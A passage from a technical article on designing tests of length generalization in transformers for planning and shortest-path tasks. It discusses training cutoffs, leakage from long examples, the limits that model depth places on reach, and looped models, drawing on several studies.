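| Colors | 15 | 181–200 | 99.3% | 63.5% (unrestricted) |
| Heavy Grippers | 121–140 | 100 | 100% | 96.2% (delete-free) |
| Heavy Grippers | 140 | 180–199 | 98.1% | 90.1% (delete-free) |

The results fit the prediction well. Both versions of Colors had near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths, so the unrestricted version failed only on larger instances.

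The tests only partly separate the number of objects from plan length. Under the paper's sampling rule, Colors plans of 100 actions have about ten objects in training, so 15 is already unfamiliar. The tests of longer plans all use 15 objects rather than ten. Adding objects also increases the number of bag–colour pairs, from 25 with five bags and five colours to 56 with seven bags and eight colours. If 100 actions are spread over more pairs, the last action on any one pair tends to lie further back in the plan.

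The third domain, Lights Out, has a fixed 5 × 5 grid, and pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. Verifying a plan requires working out whether the number of presses that affect each light is odd or even, which C-RASP cannot do. The model performed at chance on both the training lengths and longer plans. This agrees with the theory that the task is hard, but it is not evidence of a failure to generalize to longer plans.

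The model generalized perfectly on a well-formed version of Lights Out, which replaces the single "press" action with 512 actions, each specific to one light and the current state of that light and its neighbours. The plan then contains much of the information that the model would otherwise have to track.

### Verifying a plan is not finding one

Verifying a plan only requires checking its consequences, while finding one requires choosing among many possible actions, most of which don't help reach the goal. For STRIPS problems with a fixed list of facts, an ordinary computer can verify a plan in time that grows modestly with the plan's length, but finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be far harder. Sarrof and colleagues warn that transformers' performance on the two tasks may not directly reflect this gap, and that their results are not simple to extend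 to finding plans. Their proofs of failure also rely on valid plans with loops, which optimal plans never contain.

In the six-node graph, a model can verify that A, B, D, F is a route by looking up A–B, B–D and D–F in the edge list. A larger graph makes the list longer but adds no steps to the check. To find the route, or even to verify that it is the shortest, the model also has to rule out the alternatives, and their number can grow quickly with the size of the graph. A model could therefore verify four-edge routes in graphs of any size and still fail to find them in the 20-node test.

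## Holding out longer paths

A designer can make a test harder without enlarging the graph by training on queries whose start and goal are close together and testing on those where they are far apart. The node names, edge list and density then stay the same, which avoids most of the side effects of a size split. But the model still has to plan over a greater distance and write a longer answer, and either could make it fail.

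In principle, learning short paths can be enough to solve long ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy (a rule for choosing the next move) that is optimal for every nearby goal is also optimal for distant goals. The policy must choose the same move for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the route there.

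### Building a length split

The designer chooses a cutoff, the longest path length in the training set. If the cutoff is at most half the map's diameter, the test can include paths up to twice the cutoff. A program can then split each of these longer paths into two halves within the training range and check whether the model solves both halves when it fails on the whole path.

Trying several cutoffs is worthwhile. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves bounds on how long training sequences must be before a transformer generalizes to longer ones, so a model that fails with a cutoff of 10 might succeed with a cutoff of 20. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) includes a simple check of this kind, training small models at lengths of 10, 20 and 40 and testing each at three times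 its training length. The same 4 of 25 combinations of task and position code generalized at all three lengths, so the result did not depend on the cutoff.

A test path just above the length cutoff can be almost identical to a training path. With a cutoff of 20, every 21-edge shortest path consists of a 20-edge shortest path and one more edge, and the model may have trained on the first 20. Leaving a gap between training and test lengths reduces this overlap. For example, the designer can train on paths of up to 20 edges and count only paths of 25 or more in the main score. Paths of 21 to 24 edges stay out of training, but testing them separately is useful for seeing how accuracy begins to decline.

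Random queries give an uneven mix of path lengths. The six-node example from the introduction has 15 pairs of nodes. Six pairs are one edge apart, five are two apart, three are three apart, and only one is four apart. In a large open grid, longer paths are more common, because a cell has up to 4*d* other cells at distance *d*, so random queries of up to 20 edges include 20 times as many of length 20 as of length 1. If lengths near the cutoff are rare in training, accuracy may start to fall before the cutoff, and it will be unclear whether length or rarity caused the drop. The designer can avoid this by drawing equal numbers of queries at each length, if the map has enough pairs at each length.

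Long queries also differ from short ones in other ways:

- **Location.** On a 20 × 20 open grid, a start and goal 30 steps apart must lie in opposite quarters of the grid. The training set therefore needs short queries in every part of the map. The proof by Myers and colleagues likewise assumes that the policy can reach nearby goals from everywhere.
- **Number of correct answers.** On an open grid, a goal five cells across and five down has 252 shortest routes, while a goal ten across and ten down has 184,756. If any shortest route counts, the extra routes make the longer query easier. The designer can match the number of routes or use only queries with a single shortest route.
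- **Lookahead.** This needs its own cutoff. Models can generalize slightly past it, as they did from 12 to 14 in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*.

When the prompt contains the graph, selecting for long paths also changes the graph family, because graphs with long paths tend to be sparse and chain-like. A better method is to generate one pool of graphs that all contain long paths, split it by isomorphism class, and ask only short queries about the training graphs.

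A model can fail on longer paths because the answer is longer, which has little to do with search. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), most wrong answers to multiplication problems longer than those in training were too short, and many left out steps. Designers should therefore record whether wrong paths stop early. A second test could require only the first move, so that the answer stays one token long as the distance to the goal grows.

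The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training) can also affect the long-path score. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), a language model trained in the usual way did best on longer inputs after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on long paths would leak information from the test. It is safer to choose the checkpoint by accuracy on training lengths and report the long-path score at several checkpoints.

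### One map, and paths of up to 20 edges

Tong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested longer paths and new maps in the same experiment. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch in two stages. In the first, it learned from ten million random walks covering all the maps, including the maps later used for testing. After this stage it always wrote valid routes, but never the shortest one.

The second stage was fine-tuning on shortest paths of up to 20 edges in a single map, a 50 × 40 grid with some blocked edges. The prompt names the start and goal, and the model answers with a list of compass moves. Any shortest path counts as correct. The training paths averaged 13.25 edges, with a standard deviation of 4.85. Random pairs up to 20 edges apart on a large open grid would give 13.7 and 4.8, so the training set probably contained many more long paths than short ones. That makes the test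 fairer, since lengths near the cutoff were common.

On maps not used in fine-tuning, the model solved more than 90% of queries within the training lengths. Its success rate fell to 77.4% on paths of 21 to 30 edges and 53.0% on paths of 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map as on the new maps, so unfamiliar maps do not explain it. Untrained positions are also unlikely to explain it, because the random walks were much longer than any path in fine-tuning.

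The types of error also changed with path length. Within the training range, 80% of wrong answers were valid routes that were too long, and the other 20% did not reach the goal. On paths of 41 to 50 edges, 45% of wrong answers were valid routes that were too long, 49% did not reach the goal, and 6% included an impossible move. Accuracy still declined with length when Tong and colleagues accepted any valid route, so the strict scoring rule is not the only cause of the decline.

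### Accumulated errors or a failure to compose

A longer path gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so some decline would occur even if it handled each part of a long path as well as it handles a short one. To measure this effect, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two pieces within the training range and gave the model each piece as a separate query. They then split the success rate on full paths into two parts:

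P(full) = P(full | both halves) × P(both halves) + P(full, but not both halves).

| Result | 21–30 edges | 31–40 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a given half | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Solves both halves | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Solves the full path | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Solves the full path, when it solves both halves | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Solves the full path but not both halves | 8.2% | 6.1% |

If accumulated errors were the only problem, the model would solve the full path about as often as it solves two halves in a row. For the shorter group that is 0.920 × 0.920 = 0.846, and the observed rate is 0.774. For the longer group it is 0.893 × 0.893 ≈ 0.80, and the observed rate is 0.530. Accumulated errors would therefore explain a fall of about 5 percentage points between the two groups, but the actual fall is 24 points. Most of the fall comes from queries where the model can solve both halves but still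 fails on the full path.

Even a model that composes perfectly might not reach 100% in the fourth row of the table, because it could make a random slip on the full path at a point where it made none on the half. If all its errors were random slips, the expected figures would be about 85% for paths of 21 to 30 edges and 80% for longer paths. The observed 81.1% for paths of 21 to 30 edges is only a little lower, so it is modest evidence of a failure to compose. The 58.9% for longer paths is far too low for random slips to explain.

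Tong and colleagues call the problem "recursive instability", but the term doesn't explain the failure. One possible cause is that the model relies on an internal estimate of the distance to the goal. They trained a small network to read this distance from the model's internal state, sorted into ten bands of two edges each. The network chose the right band 86% of the time at the best layer, on a map it had not been trained on. If the model uses this estimate to choose moves, it would face unfamiliar distances for the first 15 moves toward a goal 35 edges away. Alternatively, it may have trouble only after the 20th move, because it never wrote a longer shortest path in fine-tuning. Recording where the first wrong move occurs would help distinguish these explanations.

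Cutting a path in half amounts to giving the model a waypoint. Myers and colleagues similarly compare reinforcement learning agents that aim for the final goal with agents that aim for a waypoint on the way. In a simple navigation task, the method whose performance dropped least without waypoints also generalized best to distant goals. An agent that moves at random also gains nothing from waypoints, so the test is useful only for models that reliably reach nearby goals.

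### The constant-error baseline

Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability *s*, whatever came before. Its success rate on a path of length ℓ is then

success(ℓ) = *s*<sup>ℓ</sup>.

With *s* = 0.99, this formula gives 82% at 20 edges and 67% at 40. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the formula's two assumptions: step accuracy is constant and independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The second assumption always holds when only shortest paths count as correct, because one wrong move makes the path too long.

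Multiplying the success rates of two halves is a way to apply this baseline without estimating *s*, since *s*<sup>2ℓ</sup> = (*s*<sup>ℓ</sup>)<sup>2</sup>. Estimating *s* gives more detail, though. Taking the middle of each length group, the results above imply these error rates:

| Query | Typical length | Success | Error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a 21–30-edge path | 13 | 92.0% | 0.6% |
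| Half of a 31–40-edge path | 18 | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| Full path, 21–30 edges | 25 | 77.4% | 1.0% |
| Full path, 31–40 edges | 35 | 53.0% | 1.8% |

The constant-error formula fits well within the training range, where the error rate is about 0.6% at both lengths. Beyond that range, the rate nearly triples. Success falls to one half at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(*s*), so a model that kept its error rate at 0.6% would not reach that point until paths had more than 100 edges. This model is already close to it at 31 to 40 edges.

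### Telling a smooth decline from a sharp cutoff

The easiest way to compare results with the baseline is to plot the logarithm of the success rate against path length. A constant error rate gives a straight line. A rise in the error rate bends the line downwards, and a sharp cutoff makes it drop suddenly. These illustrative models all have the same accuracy up to 20 edges, the longest paths in training:

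| Pattern | 10 edges | 20 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error stays at 0.6% per move | 94% | 89% | 88% | 83% | 79% |
| Error rises to 3% per move after the 20th | 94% | 89% | 86% | 65% | 48% |
| Sharp cutoff after 20 edges | 94% | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A straight line suggests that the model applies the same procedure equally reliably at every length. It does not show that the procedure is a correct algorithm, since a greedy rule that picks the wrong neighbour at 0.6% of nodes would produce the same line.

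Tong and colleagues' results look most like the second pattern. The model can still solve many longer paths, so it has learned more than a set of fixed-length answers, but something about the longer queries makes it less reliable.

A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the model's method stops working altogether at some length. The FrozenLake models that received coordinates and wrote no reasoning showed such a drop just past the longest training distance. To find the cause, the designer can train new models with a different maximum training length. If the drop moves with the maximum, the training lengths are responsible. If it stays in the same place, the network may have too few layers to search further.

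Accuracy can also collapse on long tasks that involve no planning. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five large models repetitive tasks, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They measured 19 curves of accuracy against length, and all of them fell faster than they would at a constant error rate. The length at which accuracy collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 steps. Four formulas for an accelerating decline fitted the data about equally well, so the shape of such a curve is weak evidence of what caused it.

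Sinha and colleagues identified one possible cause. They gave language models a table of numbers and told them which entries to add to a running total at each turn, so there was nothing to plan. Accuracy per turn still fell over time. It fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, which suggests that a model's own errors make later errors more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

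This effect cannot explain the decline in strict shortest-path scores. A single wrong move makes the answer wrong, so the model's errors can affect its later moves only after the answer is already wrong.

### More data, reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

Tong and colleagues also tried to improve the results by varying the training data's node coverage (the share of the training map's nodes that appear in training queries) and query diversity (the average number of goals paired with each start). The following results are for new maps with path lengths within the training range.

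Coverage mattered more than diversity. Raising diversity to its highest level increased the success rate from 8% to only 29% at 4% coverage, but from 47% to 91% at 32% coverage. With only one goal per start, raising coverage alone increased success from 8% to 78%. Very high diversity sometimes reduced success when coverage was 8% or less, perhaps because the model memorised its few nodes. For a limited budget, the paper recommends coverage of at least 32% with 8 to 32 goals per start.

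Training on more queries also worked better than training on more answers to each query. With the same small amount of data, a model trained on one answer per query scored 94% on new maps, while one trained on up to 32 answers per query scored 82%. Neither coverage nor a larger budget solved the problem with longer paths, since even the best model at each budget did worse on paths longer than 20 edges.

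Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem either. Tong and colleagues rewarded the model for each correct shortest path and trained it for up to 20 passes through the data. With more passes, ordinary fine-tuning improved at first and then got much worse on long paths, whereas reinforcement learning remained stable. But reinforcement learning never did better than the best fine-tuned checkpoint, and on paths of 41 to 50 edges it produced almost the same mix of errors.

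Tong and colleagues sampled ten answers to each query and chose either the most common or the shortest. This raised success rates, but the overall decline remained. If errors were independent and random, a model with a 53% success rate would fail all ten attempts only about once in 1,900 queries, and choosing the shortest answer that reaches the goal would almost eliminate the decline. The remaining decline suggests that many errors are systematic, although ten samples can also be too similar to count as independent attempts.

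### How a few long examples void the split

Tong and colleagues restored performance by adding paths of 32 or 34 edges. These made up about 1% of the training data and raised success on 30-edge paths to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 edges helped only slightly, even when they made up 12% of the data. Adding 80-edge paths made the results worse.

Adding a small number of long examples is a useful way to train a model, but it can also spoil a length split. A designer who accidentally let 1% of such paths into training would see a score of nearly 90% and might conclude that the model had generalized from paths of 20 edges.

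Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) found much the same effect in an earlier experiment on arithmetic. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, they trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by three-digit numbers. The models failed on longer numbers, but when 50 of the 5,000 training examples used 35-digit numbers, accuracy at that length rose to almost 100%.

But the models learned only the lengths they saw. Training on 35-digit examples did not help with other new lengths, and training on even lengths did not help with odd ones. In the path experiment, though, training on 32- and 34-edge paths did help with 30-edge paths. How far the benefit spreads may depend on the task and how the model represents positions, so a designer can't assume that a leak affects only one length.

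The share of long examples needed also shrinks as the training set grows. Jelassi and colleagues needed about 30 long examples in a set of 1,000 (3%), 70 in 10,000 (0.7%) and 100 in 100,000 (0.1%). In a large training set, one long example in a thousand may therefore be enough to invalidate the split.

*The Imitation Game* (2025) found a similar benefit from small amounts of long data when models wrote out their reasoning. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the length of the training examples determines which behaviours appear in the data and their number determines how reliably a model learns them. Many short examples may therefore be unable to replace a few long ones.

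A model may fail on long inputs even after learning most of what it needs. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), transformers trained on action sequences of up to 50 steps were tested on sequences of 200. Standard versions generalized poorly. But when the researchers used short sequences to extract explicit action rules from the same models, a planner with those rules solved every test problem. Failing a length split is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the wrong rules.

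Long examples can get into training if one program counts edges and another counts nodes, because a path with 21 nodes has 20 edges. The simplest safeguard is to recompute the path length of every training example just before training and reject any above the cutoff.

This check also has to cover answers the model generates itself. In one experiment, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* starts with paths of up to nine edges in 30-node mazes. In each later round, three models answer queries one edge longer, and training continues on the answers they agree on. The models eventually solve paths of about 30 edges. Each round tests generalization by one edge, but the final score does not show generalization from 9 edges to 30, because the models have trained on nearly every length in between.

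### Longer examples from a related task

Long training examples can affect a test of length generalization even if they come from a different task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on a main task with short examples together with an auxiliary task with longer ones. The models often generalized on the main task to the length of the auxiliary task, but they didn't when trained on the main task alone.

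One pair of tasks used loop-free mazes on an 8 × 8 grid. The main task was to write out a depth-first search, which follows one passage at a time and backtracks from dead ends, in mazes of up to 32 cells. The auxiliary task was to write the shortest path in mazes of up to 64 cells. Training on both helped the model search larger mazes, and swapping the roles of the two tasks also worked. Length is the number of cells in the maze, so size and path length grow together. The grid stayed the same and all its cell names could appear in small mazes, so new names can't explain any difficulty with larger ones.

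Whether this is leakage or transfer depends on what the experiment is meant to show. If it is meant to show that skill at one task can help with another, this is transfer, and there is good evidence for it. Cai and colleagues found that long examples alone were not enough. When the auxiliary task was only to copy the first number in an addition problem, addition did not improve at longer lengths. They also found that, in most cases, the two tasks relied on more similar attention heads when the main task generalized better. The random walks used by Tong and colleagues were also long but did not teach the model to find long shortest paths.

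The auxiliary task of writing depth-first searches in 64-cell mazes is a leak if the claim is that a model learned to plan over long distances from short examples alone. In a loop-free maze, a depth-first search contains the shortest path, and deleting the dead ends recovers it. A model that has written these searches has therefore practised nearly everything it needs to write the shortest path in a maze of that size.

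The range of the improvement also supports this stricter reading. In the addition experiments, training examples had up to 16 digits for the main task and up to 32 for the auxiliary tasks. Accuracy on the main task often improved between 17 and 32 digits but stayed low beyond 32. If the model had learned a procedure that worked at any length, the improvement would have continued past 32 digits.

A designer testing generalization from short paths should apply the same length cutoff to every related task. An auxiliary task with longer examples can go in a separate experiment, which should include test paths longer than any training path in either task. Several training runs are necessary because Cai and colleagues got very different results from the same data across five random initializations per pair of tasks.

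A length cutoff is much harder to apply to a pretrained language model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on text and code. Later checkpoints generalized better to larger mazes, even though the cell names were new to all of them. Long sequences in the pretraining data may therefore explain part of a pretrained model's success on a length split. Training the same architecture from scratch on the same short paths gives an estimate of how large that part is.

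## Checking which path lengths the model's depth can reach

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next token. If linking two nodes 12 edges apart takes more layers than the model has, it will fail on that pair however good its algorithm is. A model's reach is the greatest distance it can handle in a single pass. A length split can easily put paths beyond this reach in the test set by accident, and failures on those paths are not evidence that the model learned a shortcut.

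The distance a model's layers have to cover depends on what the model has to write. A model that answers in one token whether two nodes are connected has to cover the whole distance between them. A model that writes a path node by node gets a new pass through its layers for every node, and each pass only has to look far enough ahead to choose the next move. In the six-node example, the path from A to F has three edges but a lookahead of 1. If the model also writes out its search, including dead ends, it needs very few layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that two layers are enough for depth-first search on any directed graph, if the model's width grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

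### How each layer can triple the reach

Reach is easiest to calculate for connectivity, the task on which Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer models described in the introduction. The input is the adjacency matrix *A*, which has a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if nodes *i* and *j* share an edge or are the same node, and a 0 otherwise. The same entry of *A*<sup>*k*</sup> is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most *k* edges apart, so the positive entries in row *i* mark the nodes within *k* edges of node *i*.

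An attention layer can extend these lists in two steps:

1. It compares the lists of every pair of nodes. Two lists overlap if their nodes are at most 2*m* edges apart.
2. It gives each node the combined lists of all the nodes whose lists overlap with its own, which adds another *m* edges.

Together, these steps compute *A*<sup>*m*</sup> × *A*<sup>*m*</sup> × *A*<sup>*m*</sup> = *A*<sup>3*m*</sup>. The model starts with *m* = 1, so *L* layers reach 3<sup>*L*</sup> edges, which is 3 for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three.

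In the six-node graph, C's list contains C and A. It overlaps with the lists of A and B, and the three lists together contain A, B, C, D and E. One layer therefore connects C to every node except F, which is four edges away, and a second layer adds F.

Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer, which has no softmax and appends each layer's output to its internal state instead of adding it. With the right weights, *L* layers give perfect answers on every graph of diameter up to 3<sup>*L*</sup>. No non-negative weights give perfect answers on every graph of diameter 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 if the graphs have at least (7/3) × 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 2 nodes (23 for two layers), though the model may still be right about many of them.

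The limit also held in experiments that allowed negative weights. Simplified models with two layers were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers only on pairs up to 27 edges apart. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same 9-edge limit.

These models receive the whole adjacency matrix, with one row per node. A language model that reads a list of edges first has to assemble this information, and its layers may extend the reach more slowly. Ma and Sojoudi describe a transformer that reads directed edges as tokens and looks ahead 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> edges with *k* layers, for *k* of 3 or more. Trained models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also merge sets of reachable nodes layer by layer. Other networks advance only one edge per layer, so the same depth can give very different reaches:

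| Model | Input | Reach with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer | Adjacency matrix | 729 edges |
| Ma and Sojoudi's construction | List of directed edges | 9 edges |
| Graph network that passes messages between neighbours | Graph | 6 edges |
| Brinkmann and colleagues' trained model | List of tree edges | 5 edges |

Ma and Sojoudi's figure is what one particular set of weights achieves, and other weights might reach further.

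### Two channels, one of them a shortcut

Ye and colleagues' two-layer models were almost perfect on held-out random graphs but failed on two chains or two fully linked clusters. Depth does not explain the failure, because the chains are just within the models' reach and connected nodes in the clusters are only one edge apart. The scoring is strict, since a graph counts as wrong if any of the 400 entries in its answer is wrong. But the models had trained on a billion 20-node random graphs with an edge probability of 0.08, and neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers fixed the problem.

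The explanation comes from the form of the weights. If a simplified model with non-negative weights treats all nodes alike, whatever their names, the attention weights in each layer have the form

*W* = *a* ⊗ *I* + *b* ⊗ *J*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, *J* is a matrix of ones, and *a* and *b* are small matrices of learned coefficients. The symbol ⊗ means that each coefficient multiplies its own copy of *I* or *J*.

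The part with *I*, the algorithmic channel, combines information only between nodes whose lists overlap, and so builds up the powers of *A*. The part with *J*, the degree-counting channel, adds up information from all nodes, whether or not a path joins them. One term it produces is *AJA*, whose entry for nodes *i* and *j* is *d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of edges at node *i* plus one. In two clusters of ten nodes, this entry is 10 × 10 = 100 for every pair, connected or not. In two chains, it is 3 × 3 = 9 for any two inner nodes, even if they are in different chains.

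A model keeps relying on degree counting when too many connected pairs in its training graphs are farther apart than its depth can reach. Suppose two connected nodes are 12 edges apart and the model has two layers. The algorithmic channel gives this pair a score of zero whatever its coefficients, because the pair's entry in *A*<sup>9</sup> is zero, so only the degree-counting channel can reduce the error. Disconnected pairs penalize degree counting, which wrongly marks them as connected. If nearly all connected pairs are within reach, the algorithmic channel already accounts for them, and the penalty from disconnected pairs pushes *b* to zero.

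This account is incomplete. A three-layer model can reach 27 edges, and no two nodes in a 20-node graph are more than 19 edges apart. The model is therefore deep enough for every training graph, yet adding layers did not help.

### Restricting the training diameter

If graphs beyond the reach cause the shortcut, removing them should help. Ye and colleagues retrained the ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of diameter 9 or less, and it generalized to the two chains and did better on the two clusters. The filter does not have to remove every graph beyond the reach. In simplified models trained with some of these graphs, accuracy on the chains stayed perfect as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90% of the weights, measured by their squared size.

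The limit on diameter can also be too low. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models, which have a reach of 3, on eight-node graphs with three different limits, and tested them on pairs of chains of length 2 and 3:

- With a maximum diameter of 2, the models solved the chains of length 2 but not those of length 3.
- With a maximum of 3, they did well on both.
- With a maximum of 4, they struggled on both.

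One layer is enough for a distance of 3, so the failure with a maximum of 2 is a real failure of length generalization. This failure also suggests why extra layers did not help on 20-node graphs. A three-layer model may need examples with paths close to 27 edges long, and 20-node graphs contain none.

Training on every path length the model's depth can reach gives the model its best chance of learning the algorithm, but leaves no informative lengths for the test set. The model lacks the depth for longer paths, so failing on them wouldn't show that it hadn't learned the algorithm. The designer of the split can instead vary the structure of the test graphs, as the two-chain test does.

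### The same network trained to 5 and to 8 edges

The most direct way to rule out insufficient depth is to train the same architecture on the longer distances. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (Carotti, Pacini and colleagues, 2026) did this with networks that predict the distance from one source node to the other nodes. The training and test graphs had the same size distribution, from 40 to 60 nodes. The networks were a ten-layer GIN, which can pass information across ten edges, and a ten-layer GPS, which adds attention between all nodes.

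When trained on distances up to 5, both networks were off by about 3 on nodes 8 edges away. When trained on distances up to 8, both were accurate, so ten layers were enough and the failure came from distances missing from training. But a network that answered 5 for every longer distance would also be off by 3 at distance 8. The networks may therefore have had trouble producing larger numbers, not necessarily tracing longer paths.

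A second experiment shows the limits set by both training distance and network reach. Carotti and colleagues trained networks with a reach of 30 edges on distances up to 21, then tested them on distances up to 40. Networks with different weights in each layer got worse as soon as the distance passed 21, while those that reused the same weights got worse mainly after 30, where they ran out of steps.

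The same reasoning applies to Tong and colleagues' eight-layer model, which often failed on long paths even when it could solve each half. A few longer training examples restored its performance on 30-edge paths, so it had enough layers for that length.

### Models that reuse their layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, and its user can change the number of loops after training. The path lengths it can reach depend on that number, so a score on long paths means little without it. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes a recurrent maze network trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 30 iterations. On average, the network's output for a pixel last changed at iteration 6.2 in 9 × 9 mazes and at iteration 19.7 in 33 × 33 mazes. Accuracy on the larger mazes was still rising at iteration 120, so a test that stopped at 30 would have underestimated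 the network.

How far a model gets in each loop depends on its training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to combine a sequence of operations and give the running result at every position. When the number of training loops equalled the sequence length, the models solved one position per loop. With half as many loops they solved two positions per loop, and with a quarter as many they solved four. Multiplying the positions solved per loop by the number of test loops gives an estimate of how far a model can reach. One group of models advanced about two positions per loop, which suggests they need 16 loops for 32 positions. Their accuracy was 38% with 4 loops and 97% with 16, but fell to 78% with 48.

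A looped model does not always advance at the same speed. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026), models followed a path for eight steps through a graph where each node has one outgoing edge. The same model advanced mainly one node per loop on some inputs and two on others, then stayed at the answer. The number of loops alone does not determine how far a model gets, so a designer has to measure it.

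Failure to learn can also look like a lack of depth. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models the shuffled edges of a 16-node ring and asked which node lies a given number of steps from the start. They trained on every distance in the test, so the models did not have to generalize to longer paths. No model that applied eight or fewer layers in total solved the task. The table shows how many of five training runs succeeded with 32 layer applications:

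| Learning rate | Four layers, looped eight times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The model with 32 separate layers seemed unable to do the task at the highest learning rate, but its results at a lower rate showed that it had enough depth. Looping made training more reliable, but some runs still failed. On a 32-node ring, the looped model reached six steps in one run and no more than one in the other two, while the model with separate layers never got past one step.

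### Why more loops eventually stop helping

Extra loops can create errors of their own. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied connectivity with a simplified block that triples the number of propagation steps in each loop. Its state after *t* loops is

*H<sub>t</sub>* = *E* + γ<sup>(3<sup>*t*</sup>−1)/2</sup> (*P*<sup>3<sup>*t*</sup></sup> − *E*).

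The matrix *P* mixes each node's information with that of its neighbours. Every entry of *E* is the same, and γ is a learned number, usually slightly below 1. As *t* grows, the power of γ shrinks towards zero and only *E* remains, which makes every pair of nodes look connected.

Yang and colleagues trained this block with three loops on four-node chains and tested it on two 16-node chains. With six loops, it classified every pair correctly. With too few loops it missed connections, and with too many it reported false ones.

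Three loops are enough to span a 16-node chain, because 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 and the ends are only 15 edges apart. A correct answer can take more loops because this model needs a score above 0.5 to count a connection, while Ye and colleagues count any positive score. On a 16-node chain, Yang and colleagues' formula guarantees a score above 0.5 after about 400 propagation steps. Five loops provide 243 steps and six provide 729. For a fully trained block, the formulas guarantee correct answers on this test from six to ten loops.

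Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens this range, but it can make training harder. In a test with one set of starting weights and equal computation, blocks with up to four loops trained successfully, while blocks with six or eight barely improved. The theory assumes attention without softmax and training on the full distribution instead of a finite sample.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found a different cause of failure in looped models that follow a list of relations from one entity to the next. The models were trained on up to 11 steps and could continue somewhat further. But on inputs of length 30, one model got only 5.5% of steps right in a range starting at step 12, even though it ran more loops on longer inputs. Liang and colleagues then replaced the part of its internal state that holds the current entity with the corresponding state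 from a run on the first 20 tokens, and accuracy on the same steps rose to 83.6%. The model could still carry out the steps, but its internal state had deteriorated. It also rarely recovered from an error, so errors accumulated.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a small added layer to make a finished model take extra steps. Accuracy was 99.6% for one extra step, but in a longer test, it was only 56.3% by the third extra step.

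The ring, relation and one-edge-per-node tasks have only one way forward at each step, so they measure how far a model can follow a path without searching. That distance may be much shorter in a graph with branches, where the model has to search.

### Placing training and test lengths around the reach

A designer can use the following procedure before running a length split:

1. **Find the distance that one pass must cover.** For a yes-or-no connectivity question, this is the path length. For a path written node by node, it is the largest lookahead at any step.
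2. **Train a reference model.** It should have the same architecture as the main model but train on every distance up to the longest planned test distance, using different graphs from the test. Several learning rates and random initializations are necessary. The longest distance at which the best run stays accurate is a working estimate of the reach, and is safer than a formula such as 3<sup>*L*</sup>.
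3. **Remove training examples beyond the reach.** In a connectivity task that labels every pair, this means removing whole graphs. The filter also removes many sparse, chain-like graphs, so models trained with and without it need the same test set.
4. **Put the main test between the training cutoff and the reach.** With a reach of 9, the designer could train on distances up to 6 and test on 7 to 9. Results for 10 or more belong in a separate group.
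5. **Fix the number of loops in advance.** A looped model needs a rule chosen before the test, such as one loop per edge. As with checkpoints, the test score must not decide the number. The reference model should follow the same rule.

For a cutoff of 6 and test distances of 7 to 9, the two models can give these results:

| Main model, trained to 6 | Reference model, trained to 9 | Interpretation |
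|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The main model generalizes to longer distances. |
| Fails | Succeeds | The architecture has enough depth, so the missing distances are the likely cause. |
| Fails | Fails | The architecture may have too few layers, or training may have failed. |

If both models fail, the designer can add layers and repeat the learning-rate search. If the new reference model succeeds, the main model needs the same number of layers before its long-path score can provide any evidence about the algorithm.

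## Holding out whole families of graphs

A model can solve larger graphs and longer paths than it trained on and still depend on a pattern that all its training graphs share. If the training graphs are all trees, for example, there is only one route between any two nodes, so the model never has to find the shorter of two. Testing on a different graph family can reveal this dependence. But two families usually also differ in path length, lookahead and density, any of which could explain a lower score.

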